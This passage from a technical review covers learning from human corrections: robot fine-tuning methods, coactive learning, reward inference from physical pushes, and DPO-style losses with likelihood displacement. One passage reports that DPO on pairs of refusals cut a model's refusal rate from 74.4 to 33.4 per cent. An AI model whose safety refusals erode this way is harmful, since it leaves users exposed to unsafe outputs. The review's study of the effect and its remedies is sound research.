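| π0.5, unchanged | 53% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on demonstrations | 71% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on corrections | 68% | 30% |
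| Learning the difference from corrections | 64% | 69% |
| FlowDAgger | 78% | 88% |

Even FlowDAgger lowered success on one of the five tasks, from 96 to 56 per cent. On eight tasks with real robots, 5 to 20 episodes with corrections raised average success from 48 to 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for full fine-tuning. The method can only produce actions that the model can already generate. If a correction lies far outside that range, running the generator backwards finds the nearest action within it, and the robot needs retraining to get closer.

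*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses near misses, where the robot almost succeeds. A person nudges the arm with a virtual-reality controller while the policy keeps running. A small adapter with about 10,000 trainable parameters learns to adjust the policy's velocity towards the corrected action. A second small network switches the adapter on only in situations like those the person corrected.

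The researchers picked four hard situations in each of four real tasks, where the original policy had succeeded in only 4 of 160 trials. With ten corrected runs for each situation, FlowCorrect succeeded in 134 trials, and retraining the whole policy on the same data succeeded in 147. Over a grid of 30 ordinary positions for each task, however, FlowCorrect raised average success from 50 to 65 per cent, while retraining raised it to only 58. Without the gate, FlowCorrect averaged 54 per cent on these positions. FlowCorrect also needed less than a quarter of the memory that retraining did.

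The gate could not separate corrections that were close together. In the pick-and-place task, two of the hard positions were near each other but needed nudges in different directions. The adapter learned one perfectly but applied much the same nudge to the other, where it succeeded in 3 trials out of 10.

### What copying takes for granted

All these methods assume that the person acts well. The guarantees for cloning and DAgger are relative to the expert, so a learner that perfectly copies a clumsy teacher will also be clumsy. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, class DAgger among the methods that do not account for errors in feedback, and they doubt that people can easily provide feedback without errors. They cite a study by Muxfeldt and colleagues, which found almost no correlation between how well people assembled parts by hand and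 how well they did so by guiding a robot arm.

Copying also assumes that the whole corrected segment is worth repeating, but a change of control can add motion that isn't. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, when people took over completely instead of pushing against a running policy, the handover disturbed the arm, and the learner could not distinguish the jolt from the correction. Networks trained on these takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, and their success rates were 45 and 30 percentage points lower on the two tasks.

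The last assumption is that the rejected action carries no further information. Suppose the person guides the cup around the front of the laptop. The robot may have been heading for the middle of the keyboard, for one corner, or along a good route that the person misjudged. If the person took over in the same state each time, cloning receives the same examples in all three cases. HG-DAgger discards the robot's original action, and methods that learn the difference between the original and corrected actions subtract the original, but neither treats it as something to avoid.

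### Should a robot copy recovery motions?

A person who takes over from a robot that is about to fail often has to undo something before trying again, such as backing a hanger out of a shirt collar. Wang and Fitzgerald objected to treating corrections as demonstrations because such a recovery may not be behaviour anyone would want overall. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that these motions are poor ways to complete a task but argue that robots should copy them anyway.

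RaC trains a flow-matching policy with the usual loss and changes only what people record. In each intervention, the person must first return the robot to a familiar earlier state (the recovery) and then complete the current stage of the task (the correction). The run then ends, because any later stages would start from states that the robot had reached only with help.

Retreating is arguably easier to learn than succeeding. A hanger has many acceptable positions above a shirt but very few inside the collar, so a retreat needs less precision. A robot that can retreat can also try again. If each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time and failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94 per cent of the time. But a robot that misjudges the collar in the same way each time gains nothing from trying again.

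Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues found them in under 4 per cent of the episodes they sampled from DROID, a large public dataset of robot demonstrations. In a simulated assembly task, the ratio of correction to recovery was between 3 and 10 when people intervened without the recovery rule, and between 1 and 2 with RaC.

With five hours of data, RaC hung a shirt in 78.3 per cent of trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75 per cent on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the comparison on Hu and colleagues' own robot is fairer. There, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations and also beat HG-DAgger.

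A policy trained on many recoveries may start to recover when nothing is wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, report about a tenth as many needless recoveries when people correct the robot before an error instead of after it. RaC's results do not rule out the problem. In simulation, its successful runs took longer than those of the other methods. Hu and colleagues attribute this to useful recoveries, but they did not count how many were necessary. They also found that success rose with the number of recoveries per run, but they compared policies across rounds of training, and the later policies had more data of every kind.

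Both findings can be true, because recoveries help more when the robot fails often. When it hangs a shirt, one missed collar can end the attempt, so getting a second try is worth a few unnecessary retreats. On a task the robot already does reliably, unnecessary retreats waste time and give it more chances to fail.

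## How can a system infer a reward from corrections read as comparisons?

A robot that copies corrections learns what to do in the situations where people stepped in. If it infers a reward instead, it can also plan for situations that nobody has corrected. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the robot's arm closer to one table, and the robot then also moves closer to a second table. The robot infers what the person values from the difference between the original and corrected behaviour, so it needs the original, which cloning discards.

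### Asking only for an improvement

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gave an early formal account of learning from people who improve a system's answers. In coactive learning, the system presents an answer, such as a list of search results or a translation, and the user returns a better one, though not necessarily the best possible. The user never gives a score.

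Any guarantee has to depend on how much better it is. Let U be the value of an answer to the user, y the original, ȳ the corrected version and y* the best possible answer. The feedback is *α-informative* if

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α × [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ

Here α (0 < α ≤ 1) is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves, and the slack ξ ≥ 0 covers cases where the user falls short of that share. If a perfect email would be 10 points better than the draft and the user's edits gain 2 points, the condition holds with α = 0.2 and no slack.

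The learning algorithm, called the preference perceptron, assumes that U is a weighted sum of features. In each round it presents the answer that scores highest under its current weights w. When the correction arrives, it adds the features of the corrected answer and subtracts those of the original:

new w = w + features(ȳ) − features(y)

Regret is the gap in value between the best answer and the one the system presented. After T rounds,

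average regret ≤ (total slack) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector. Without slack, a hundred times as many corrections cut the bound to a tenth. The algorithm does not need to know α, though halving α doubles the bound. If harmful corrections keep arriving at a steady rate, the first term never shrinks.

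The proof tracks the length of the learned weights w and their overlap with the true weights over T rounds. The system presents the answer its weights rank highest, so each update adds a direction that those weights do not favour, and the length of w grows at most in proportion to √T. The overlap grows in each round by exactly the amount the user improved the answer. If the improvements stayed large, the overlap would grow in proportion to T, faster than the length of w, which is impossible. The improvements must therefore shrink on average, and under the α condition this means that little remains to improve.

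No algorithm can beat the √T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a series of T unrelated questions with two answers each, in which the user always wants the answer the system did not give. The user returns the perfect answer every time, so α is 1, yet the average regret is 2/√T, which equals the upper bound. In the worst case, then, ideal demonstrations give no faster rate than partial improvements, and the quality of the corrections affects only the constant.

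Their experiments suggest that weak feedback raises regret less than the bound implies. On a search-ranking task, regret was higher with α = 0.1 than with α = 1, but by much less than a factor of ten, because simulated users often gave better feedback than the weaker condition required. To check whether real behaviour yields improvements, the researchers took records of 16 undergraduates answering questions with Google and moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list. By independent assessors' ratings, the new list was better in about 60 per cent of cases and worse in about 10 per cent.

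### One update by hand

Suppose the robot scores a path by two features, its total length and its length over the laptop, both in metres. Path A goes straight over the laptop and has features (1.0, 0.4). Path B goes around it and has features (1.3, 0). The robot starts with weights of −1 and 0, so it scores paths only by total length and chooses A. The person corrects A to B.

The difference in features, B minus A, is (0.3, −0.4). Adding it to the weights gives (−0.7, −0.4).

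| | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1.0, 0) | −1.00 | −1.30 |
| After one correction | (−0.7, −0.4) | −0.86 | −0.91 |
| After two corrections | (−0.4, −0.8) | −0.72 | −0.52 |

The first correction moves the weights in the right direction but not far enough, so the robot goes over the laptop again and the person has to repeat the correction. The correction shows that the person will accept 0.3 metres of extra travel to avoid 0.4 metres over the laptop, so the laptop weight should be at least 0.75 times the length weight. The ratio is 0.57 after one update and 2 after two. The second update goes well past the minimum, and the robot may now take longer detours than the person would want.

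Schmittle and colleagues show that this update is a gradient step on the loss 1 + w · [features(y) − features(ȳ)]. Training with the Bradley–Terry model moves the weights in the same direction but multiplies the step by the probability the learner assigned to the wrong choice. In the example, that probability starts at 0.57, so the first step would be a little over half as large. Later steps would shrink towards zero as the learner assigned more probability to the person's choice.

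### People who make only small edits

The α condition requires a correction to achieve a fixed share of the total possible improvement, which is hard for someone correcting a long delivery route. The person may see that two stops are in the wrong order without seeing that the whole route should run the other way. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) replaces this with a weaker condition. Each small edit must gain at least κ, and the person stops when no available edit gains that much. The system must also present an answer that no single edit could improve according to its own weights.

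They measure the person's effort, in edits, instead of regret. For the ordinary perceptron, the average number of edits per problem is at most 2R‖w*‖ / (κ√T). They also tried multiplying each update by the number of edits the person made, so that answers needing more edits change the weights more. The bound then becomes 4R²‖w*‖² / (κ²T). If R‖w*‖/κ is 5, both bounds allow an average of one edit per problem after 100 problems. After 10,000, the ordinary perceptron's bound is 0.1 and the weighted version's is 0.01. The weighted version therefore needs at most 100 edits in total, however long it runs, provided that the person makes no errors and a linear reward fits their preferences exactly.

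In simulations, the weighted version did best at planning paths and at the travelling-salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of points), but it did worst with four salespeople and no noise. Goetschalckx and colleagues suspect that it gave too much weight to the first few problems, which needed the most correction. They also tested updates large enough to fit each new correction fully. These generally did worse than the perceptron updates because any noise in the correction went straight into the weights.

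### From a push to a whole path

A search engine receives a complete corrected list, but a robot arm feels only a force at one instant. Losey and colleagues, whose group first published this approach in 2017, therefore have to work out what path the person had in mind:

intended path = original path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

The constant μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A determines how the rest of the path follows the point the person moved. They choose an A that penalises abrupt changes in velocity, so the displacement is greatest at the push and falls linearly to zero at the start and the goal. If a push moves the middle of the path by 10 centimetres, the points halfway from there to either end move by 5.

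The next step is to decide what the path reveals. Losey and colleagues model the person as choosing a path with a high reward that stays close to the robot's own, because pushing takes effort. Strictly, the learner would have to compare the intended path with every other path the person could have chosen. That sum is too expensive to compute while someone is holding the arm, so they approximate it around the robot's original path. Only the difference between the two rewards then depends on the weights, and the update is the perceptron's again with a learning rate in front:

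new weights = old weights + rate × [features(intended path) − features(original path)]

The robot replans immediately and finishes the task with the new weights. In a simulated version of the laptop task, it learned to go around the laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

In the study with ten people, participants pushed the learning robot less, and for less time, than they pushed a robot with a conventional controller. They rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the conventional one. They did not find it more predictable, and one remarked that a hard push sometimes seemed to send it "into another mode". The researchers had shown everyone the desired path beforehand, so the study tested whether people could convey a known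 goal, not whether the robot could discover their own preferences.

A push meant to lower the cup may also tilt it, and the update treats both changes as deliberate. Losey and colleagues tried changing only the weight of the feature that had changed most. In the hand-worked example, the length weight then stays at −1, while the laptop weight becomes −0.4 after the first correction and −0.8 after the second. The robot still needs two corrections, but the final ratio is 0.8, just above the required 0.75.

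In a simulation where the person tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body, the restricted update reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with 12 people, it learned a more accurate reward when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle better but learned the height less well. It made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

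Both updates also treat each push as independent, although a person may need several connected pushes to show one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach by interpreting such pushes together.

### When one update fits both readings

Losey and colleagues note that their update matches the preference perceptron, and also matches an established method for learning from demonstrations if the learner treats the intended path as a new demonstration. Jeon and colleagues similarly note that the feedback in an earlier system can be read equally well as a demonstration or as a comparison between the improved path and the original. The system's designers had treated the improved path as a demonstration but taken only one gradient step towards fitting it.

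The two readings lead to different updates if the learner keeps training on the same correction. A learner fitting a demonstration subtracts the features of whichever path it currently ranks highest. At first this is the robot's own path, A, so the step is the same as for a comparison. Once B has overtaken A, the top path may be C, the route round the back of the laptop, and the demonstration learner then pushes C below B. Fitting the comparison doesn't require this, because the person never compared B with C. Whether such a system treats corrections as demonstrations or as preferences therefore depends partly on how long it trains on each one.

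### How far should one correction spread?

The intended path is partly the designer's guess, and the guess affects what the robot learns. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) studied a setting where the person watches the robot's path and then moves one point on it. The robot looks for the path through the new point that changes the original least, and which path that is depends on how the robot measures change.

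If the system measures the distance between matching points, only the corrected point moves and the path gets a sudden spike. If it measures changes in velocity, as in Losey and colleagues' method, the correction tapers linearly toward both ends of the path. A bell-shaped spread is another option, and its width can be adjusted. The same weight update can be used with all of these options.

In simulation, wide spreads worked best in simple scenes. In cluttered scenes, they moved the path past objects the person had not been thinking about, and the learner changed the weights of those objects too. A guarantee like the one for coactive learning applies only if the whole inferred path is better on average, not just the point the person moved.

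Zhang and Dragan then asked 26 students to correct a real robot arm. The robot learned better with the velocity measure than with the spike, clearly in one scene and marginally in the other, and the students said its inferred paths were closer to what they had meant. Some students could correct any point, while others were told to correct the point where the robot's path was furthest from the ideal. Those who chose freely taught the robot better, although they rated their corrections as less successful. The designer must still pick a spread in advance, and the right one depends on the scene.

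### Corrections that the robot's features cannot explain

Suppose the robot's only features are path length and distance over the laptop, and a person pushes the cup down because they want it closer to the table. The push makes the path slightly longer and changes nothing else that the robot measures. The perceptron update would lower the penalty on length, so the robot would learn that the person doesn't mind long paths.

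Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to detect such cases. They use the noisy-choice formula, but the robot estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the reward weights after each input. If some set of weights makes the push look sensible, the estimate of β is high. If the push looks like a poor choice under every set of weights, the estimate is near zero, and the robot should conclude that it does not understand the correction.

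A low β does not show why the robot failed to understand a push, because a clumsy push and a sensible push about a missing feature can look the same. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error, in which the robot's existing features happen to explain the push fairly well even though the person cares about something the robot cannot represent. This error becomes more likely as the robot's set of possible rewards gets richer, and only a larger and more varied set of corrections can expose it. Their tests covered motion planning with few features.

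Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) goes further by having the person teach the robot the missing feature. According to Ngui and colleagues, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to well clear of it. A neural network then learns a value that falls steadily along this path, using a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model. The robot must still detect that a feature is missing before it can prompt the person to teach it.

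### Learning a reward without a list of features

Mehta and Losey replace the list with a neural network that scores each state. The reward of a path is the sum of its states' scores. Such a network can fit almost any small set of comparisons, so the learner needs more than the person provides.

It makes its own by adding smooth random bends to the path the person showed, on the assumption that the person preferred that path to the slightly different ones nearby. For each correction, the loss has two parts:

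loss = −log P(corrected segment over original segment) − average of log P(corrected segment over bent copies of it)

Both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model. The first part is the preference reading, which only ranks B above A. The second part also ranks B above its immediate neighbours. It is a local version of the demonstration reading, with a choice set that includes small variations on the correction but not every path across the table.

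Full demonstrations contribute only comparisons with bent copies, and rankings contribute only the pairs the person ranked. The learner adds up all the losses and trains three networks on the total. If the networks rank two paths differently, the learner can have the person rank a pair that would resolve the difference. It then uses a standard trajectory optimiser to plan motion from the reward, so the person beside the arm doesn't have to wait through the long trial and error of reinforcement learning.

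Mehta and Losey first tested combinations of feedback with 15 simulated people, who each gave six inputs on two cup-carrying tasks. Combining two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings produced lower regret than six inputs of any one or two types. Among those partial combinations, corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations did best. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage of corrections to timing. The robot updates after each correction, so the next one addresses its current mistakes, whereas demonstrations all arrive at the start. Behaviour cloning did about as well as the corrections-only version. The full method matched a Bayesian learner that knew all the relevant features.

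They then compared the new method with a feature-based coactive learner and FERL. Ten simulated people gave each method one demonstration and 19 corrections on a real robot arm. FERL also received ten extra demonstrations for every missing feature. The table compares the new method's final regret with that of the other two.

| What the robot knew | Cup near the table | Avoiding the laptop | Keeping the cup upright |
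|---|---|---|---|
| All the features | No clear difference | Worse than FERL, similar to coactive | Worse than both |
| Only the distance to the goal | Better than FERL, no clear difference from coactive | Better than both | Better than both |
| No features | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

A good list of features helps a system learn more from each correction, but an incomplete list can put it at a disadvantage. In another simulation, of 500 people, a feature-based method that learned from demonstrations and rankings got worse as it received more rankings, because it fit each ranking using the two features on its list instead of the one that was missing.

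The user study had 15 participants, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup low over a table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each participant taught the robot with four algorithms, giving six inputs to each. Mehta and Losey's method had the lowest average regret on every task, but its advantage over behaviour cloning was statistically significant only for keeping away from the person. Participants thought it learned better than all the alternatives, but they did not clearly prefer it to behaviour cloning for future use.

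This is weak evidence about corrections in particular. Under cloning, participants could have corrected part of a motion, but after two demonstrations the robot was so far off that they kept demonstrating the whole task. The new method also received corrections and rankings, so the two conditions differed in feedback as well as algorithm. The experiments varied the types of feedback but not the two parts of the correction loss, so they don't show whether the comparison with the original or with the bent copies contributes more. If a hurried person leaves an obvious improvement unmade, the robot will learn from the bent copies to avoid it. Mehta and Losey recognise that people's inputs can have a persistent bias, as when someone cannot reach the far side of the table and every demonstration stops short.

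Wang and Fitzgerald use comparisons without the bent copies. They trained networks on 876 corrections from 120 people, scoring each path by the average value of its states. One version compares the whole corrected path with the whole planned path. Another divides both paths into 30 matching points and assumes that the corrected path is better at each one, which gives 30 comparisons per correction. This is a strong assumption, because a good detour can begin by moving away from the goal. They had no record of what people valued, so they tested whether the networks could infer where each person wanted the robot to go. Comparing corrected with planned paths was particularly effective for inferring these goals, while pairs drawn from the motion before the intervention were more useful for predicting when people would step in.

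### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Better algorithms cannot recover information that a correction does not contain. Dragging the arm changes several things at once, so Ngui and colleagues let the person change the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in an extended-reality display until the motion becomes acceptable. The motion's length, speed and posture stay the same, so only the moved object can explain the edit.

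The FERRET system learns from edits to either the arm's path or the scene, using the same kind of loss as FERL. One version of its network describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. To this network, moving the laptop to the left is the same as moving the hand to the right, so it can use both kinds of edit.

When a cup that the robot did not need to avoid stood beside the laptop, no network could identify from arm movements which object mattered, so all of them learned to avoid the area around both. When the traces instead recorded the laptop being moved away, the version with relative positions learned something close to the correct rule. Two versions that had to learn the relations between objects marked too wide an area as costly, and FERL could not link the cost to the laptop at all.

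The researchers also tried a conditional rule, to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They used arm movements and examples showing that a closed cup made no difference. The networks that learned relations on their own did best on this rule, with almost no error for the closed cup.

Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and have not yet tested how people would choose between moving the arm and moving the scene. They also suggest that an edit could show how strong a preference is. If someone moves the laptop just far enough to make the path acceptable, the learner finds out how far away the laptop must be for that person, which an ordinary comparison between two paths does not reveal.

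## How can a policy be trained directly on pairs of original and corrected behaviour?

Once a robot has inferred a reward, it still has to plan with it. For language models, the usual equivalent is reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This takes a lot of computing and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, can use a correction directly, with the edited email as the better response and the draft as the worse one.

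### From a reward to a loss

DPO keeps the goal of the reinforcement learning it replaces. The policy π should earn a high reward without moving far from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

goal = average of r(y) − β × average of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both averages are taken over responses y sampled from the policy. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β determines how heavily that movement is penalised. The designer sets this β, unlike the earlier β, which described how reliably people choose.

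The policy that best meets this goal is the reference policy, tilted towards responses with high rewards:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Let L(y) stand for the log-ratio log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. It starts at zero, rises if training makes y more likely and falls if training makes y less likely. DPO minimises

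loss = −log σ(β × [L(corrected) − L(original)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each training step pushes the corrected response up and the original down, and pushes harder when the current log-ratios rank the pair wrongly. A robot can use the same loss on two actions from the same state, provided its policy can calculate the probability of an action. Diffusion and flow-matching policies do not readily supply one.

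The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, however wide it already is. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets a target for the gap:

loss = [L(corrected) − L(original) − 1/(2β)]²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for the log-ratio gap between the corrected and original outputs is 5. Berger and colleagues chose IPO because a post-edit is always preferred to the translation it replaced, and when the preference never varies, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) drops the reference policy from the DPO loss and adds a cloning term, −log π(corrected).

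### How correction pairs differ from ordinary comparisons

In standard DPO, the reference model generates two responses and a person picks the better one, so the model might well produce either. In a correction pair, the model generates only the original. The corrected version keeps much of the original but may contain phrases the model would hardly ever produce.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such pairs using GPT-4-turbo instead of a person to make the corrections. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo improved each answer while changing as little as possible. Before training, Llama assigned a high probability to the original answers and a low one to the revisions.

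That difference matters because DPO and IPO measure change from the reference policy. Suppose a draft starts out 1,000 times as likely as the edited email. Reaching IPO's target of 5 improves the edited email's relative odds by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, but the model is still nearly seven times as likely to write the draft as the edited email. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that, after training, their models' log-ratios ranked the pairs correctly, but the original answers were still more likely than the revisions.

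### How the corrected output can become less likely

A more serious weakness is that the loss can fall while the corrected output becomes less likely than it was before training. The table shows two ways the gap between the log-ratios can reach 2 when β = 0.1.

| | L(corrected) | L(original) | Loss | Probability of the corrected output, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
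| Corrected rises, original falls | +1 | −1 | 0.598 | 2.72 |
| Both fall | −1 | −3 | 0.598 | 0.37 |

The loss is the same in the last two rows because it depends only on the gap. In the last row, though, the model has become much less likely to do what the person showed it.

When the original and corrected versions both lose probability, other outputs gain it. Suppose the output is a one-line reply, and the model at first gave the original a 30 per cent chance and the corrected version 20 per cent. In the last row, these fall to 1.5 and 7.4 per cent. The probability of all other replies combined rises from 50 to 91 per cent, although nobody has compared any of them.

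*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. It can easily happen because of the shape of the loss. If the preferred response has a 20 per cent probability, its log-probability can rise by at most 1.6, at which point the response is certain, but the log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can therefore come to dominate training.

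### Why similar pairs are prone to it

A network uses the same parameters for both outputs, so pushing one down can drag the other with it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when this happens. Let g_c and g_o be the gradients for the corrected and original outputs, meaning the directions in which the parameters must move to make each one more likely. After one small DPO step,

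change in log π(corrected) ≈ C × (‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_o)

change in log π(original) ≈ C × (g_c · g_o − ‖g_o‖²)

where C is a positive number. If the two directions have nothing in common, the product g_c · g_o is zero, the corrected output rises and the original falls. Now let the squared lengths be 4 and 9 and the product 5. The corrected output changes by −C and the original by −4C. The gap has widened, as the loss requires, but both outputs have become less likely.

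According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had already noticed that preferred responses lost probability when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. Yuan and colleagues trace this to the text after the edit. If a user changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in the first line of an email and leaves the rest alone, the words before the date have the same context in both versions, so training's opposing effects on their probability cancel. "Tuesday" itself gains probability.

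The problem begins with the word after the date, which is the same in both versions of the email. Suppose the model gives this word a probability of 0.9 after "Tuesday", the correct date, and 0.8 after "Thursday", because the rest of the email fits Tuesday better. Each push is proportional to one minus the word's probability, so the upward push has strength 0.1 and the downward push 0.2. The network represents the two contexts almost identically, so both pushes act on much the same parameters, and the word becomes less likely. The same happens for every shared word after the date, and over a long email the small losses can outweigh the gain on the date.

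Yuan and colleagues checked the prediction by training the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the right answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the right one became less likely, and its probability fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". However, the gradients in the longer cases did not quite meet the theory's formal condition for a fall. They suspect that their approximation for small steps was too loose.

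Razin and colleagues found that surface similarity is a poor predictor in general. They sorted the pairs in two public preference datasets by edit distance, trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and saw no relation between edit distance and displacement. A score based on the model's internal representations of the two responses ranked the groups correctly:

score = (sum of states for corrected) · (sum of states for original) − ‖sum of states for corrected‖²

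The states are the vectors from which the network predicts each token. This does not rule out a problem with lightly edited text. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains separate answers to the same prompt, so even its closest pairs probably differ more than a draft and a copy with only the date changed. High-scoring pairs also tended to have a longer rejected response, which may cause trouble for users who mostly shorten what an assistant writes.

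Displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. They argue that training moves the model along the difference between the vectors for the two words. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of the negative meaning the words share, and the result can point towards "Yes".

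The same thing happened in a more realistic test of using DPO to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, one better than the other. Training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. A person who corrects only the wording of a refusal also creates a pair of two refusals.

In many other cases displacement does little harm, because the probability moves to responses that are just as good. *ECHO* (2026) describes it as routine but dangerous when the freed probability gathers on a few tokens. Harm is more likely in tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

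### What each remedy fixes

The most direct remedy is to add a cloning term, as CPO does. In the example where both outputs become less likely, the DPO loss drops by 0.095, but −log π(corrected) rises by 1, so with equal weights the combined loss rises by 0.905. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the corrected output becomes less likely than under the reference policy. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) recommends it particularly for pairs that differ by small edits. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a dataset of summaries, the preferred summaries became more likely with CPO and with DPO-Positive, but less likely with DPO.

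A cloning term helps keep the corrected output likely, but it also makes it harder to lower the probability of the original when the two share most of their text. Like treating the correction as a demonstration, it teaches the model any faults the user left in the email. DPO-Positive is milder because its penalty stops once the corrected email is as likely as it was at the start of training.

Another option is to clone the corrected outputs before training on the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues suggest this when the original outputs came from another model, because it gives DPO a reference policy closer to the data. It also helps when the corrected output starts out so unlikely that ranking it above the original would not get the model to write it. But cloning first does not change the loss in the second stage, so the corrected output can still lose probability there. When Razin and colleagues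 cloned "No" before training the model to prefer it to "Never", the probability of "No" still fell sharply.

Anchored preference optimisation, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, gives each output its own term instead of scoring only the gap. The version called APO-zero uses

loss = −σ(β × L(corrected)) + σ(β × L(original))

At the start of training, this pushes in the same direction as DPO, but the two differ later because here each push weakens as its own log-ratio moves away from zero. If the log-ratios have fallen to −10 for the corrected output and −30 for the original, with β = 0.1, the upward push on the corrected output is more than four times as strong as the downward push on the original, whereas DPO would still weight the two equally.

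Whether training should make the corrected response more likely depends on how good the model already is. If the better response in a pair deserves 8 out of 10 and the model usually writes responses worth 9, copying the better response makes the model worse. For such data, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers it more for the worse one. A competent correction of the model's own response should be better than what the model usually writes, so APO-zero, which makes the corrected response more likely, is the natural choice, at least until the model improves beyond the corrections.

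They tested these losses on the 32,000 minimal revisions and on a second dataset, in which GPT-4-turbo answered without seeing Llama's answer. The table shows the change in Llama's score, in percentage points, on two versions of a benchmark of hard questions with known answers.

| Loss | Minimal revisions, June test | Minimal revisions, August test | Fresh answers, June test | Fresh answers, August test |
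|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −1.20 | −6.50 | +1.65 |

APO-zero's lead over DPO on the minimal revisions was large on one version and small on the other, and each figure comes from the best of 18 saved models. The gap between the datasets is more consistent. A fresh answer differs from Llama's in many ways unrelated to quality, and a model trained to contrast the two also learns those differences. Plain cloning did best on the fresh answers, with gains of 2.45 and 5.05 points. For human corrections, this suggests that contrastive training suits targeted edits and that complete rewrites may be safer to copy, though no person made any of these revisions.

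A different approach goes to the source of the problem in the email example, the shared words after the edit. *MuSC* (2025) uses a form of DPO that gives each token a weight w:

loss = −log σ(β × [sum of w × log-ratio over the corrected tokens − sum of w × log-ratio over the original tokens])

Ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of 1. Setting the weights of shared tokens to 0 limits the loss to what the person changed. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trains models to be less sycophantic in conversations about autism therapy, finds the changed tokens automatically. It raises their weight and lowers the weight of shared tokens, but only in the rejected response. In the email example, any weight below 0.5 on the draft's shared words would make the upward push stronger than the downward one.

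People can also mark the changes as they make them. For *RLHF-V* (2023), annotators corrected only the factually wrong parts of a model's responses about images, and training weighted those segments separately, as *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) explains. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a few tokens with very large drops accounted for much of the displacement it measured, which is another reason to work token by token.

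Token weights stop the shared text from lowering the probability of the corrected output, but they don't help with pairs such as "No" and "Never", where the changed words themselves are too similar. Razin and colleagues propose filtering out such pairs. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than a cloning term did. Filtering corrections this way could discard most of what users provide. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them in a planned training sequence, and on UltraFeedback it outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with a cloning term.

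### Turning demonstrations into pairs

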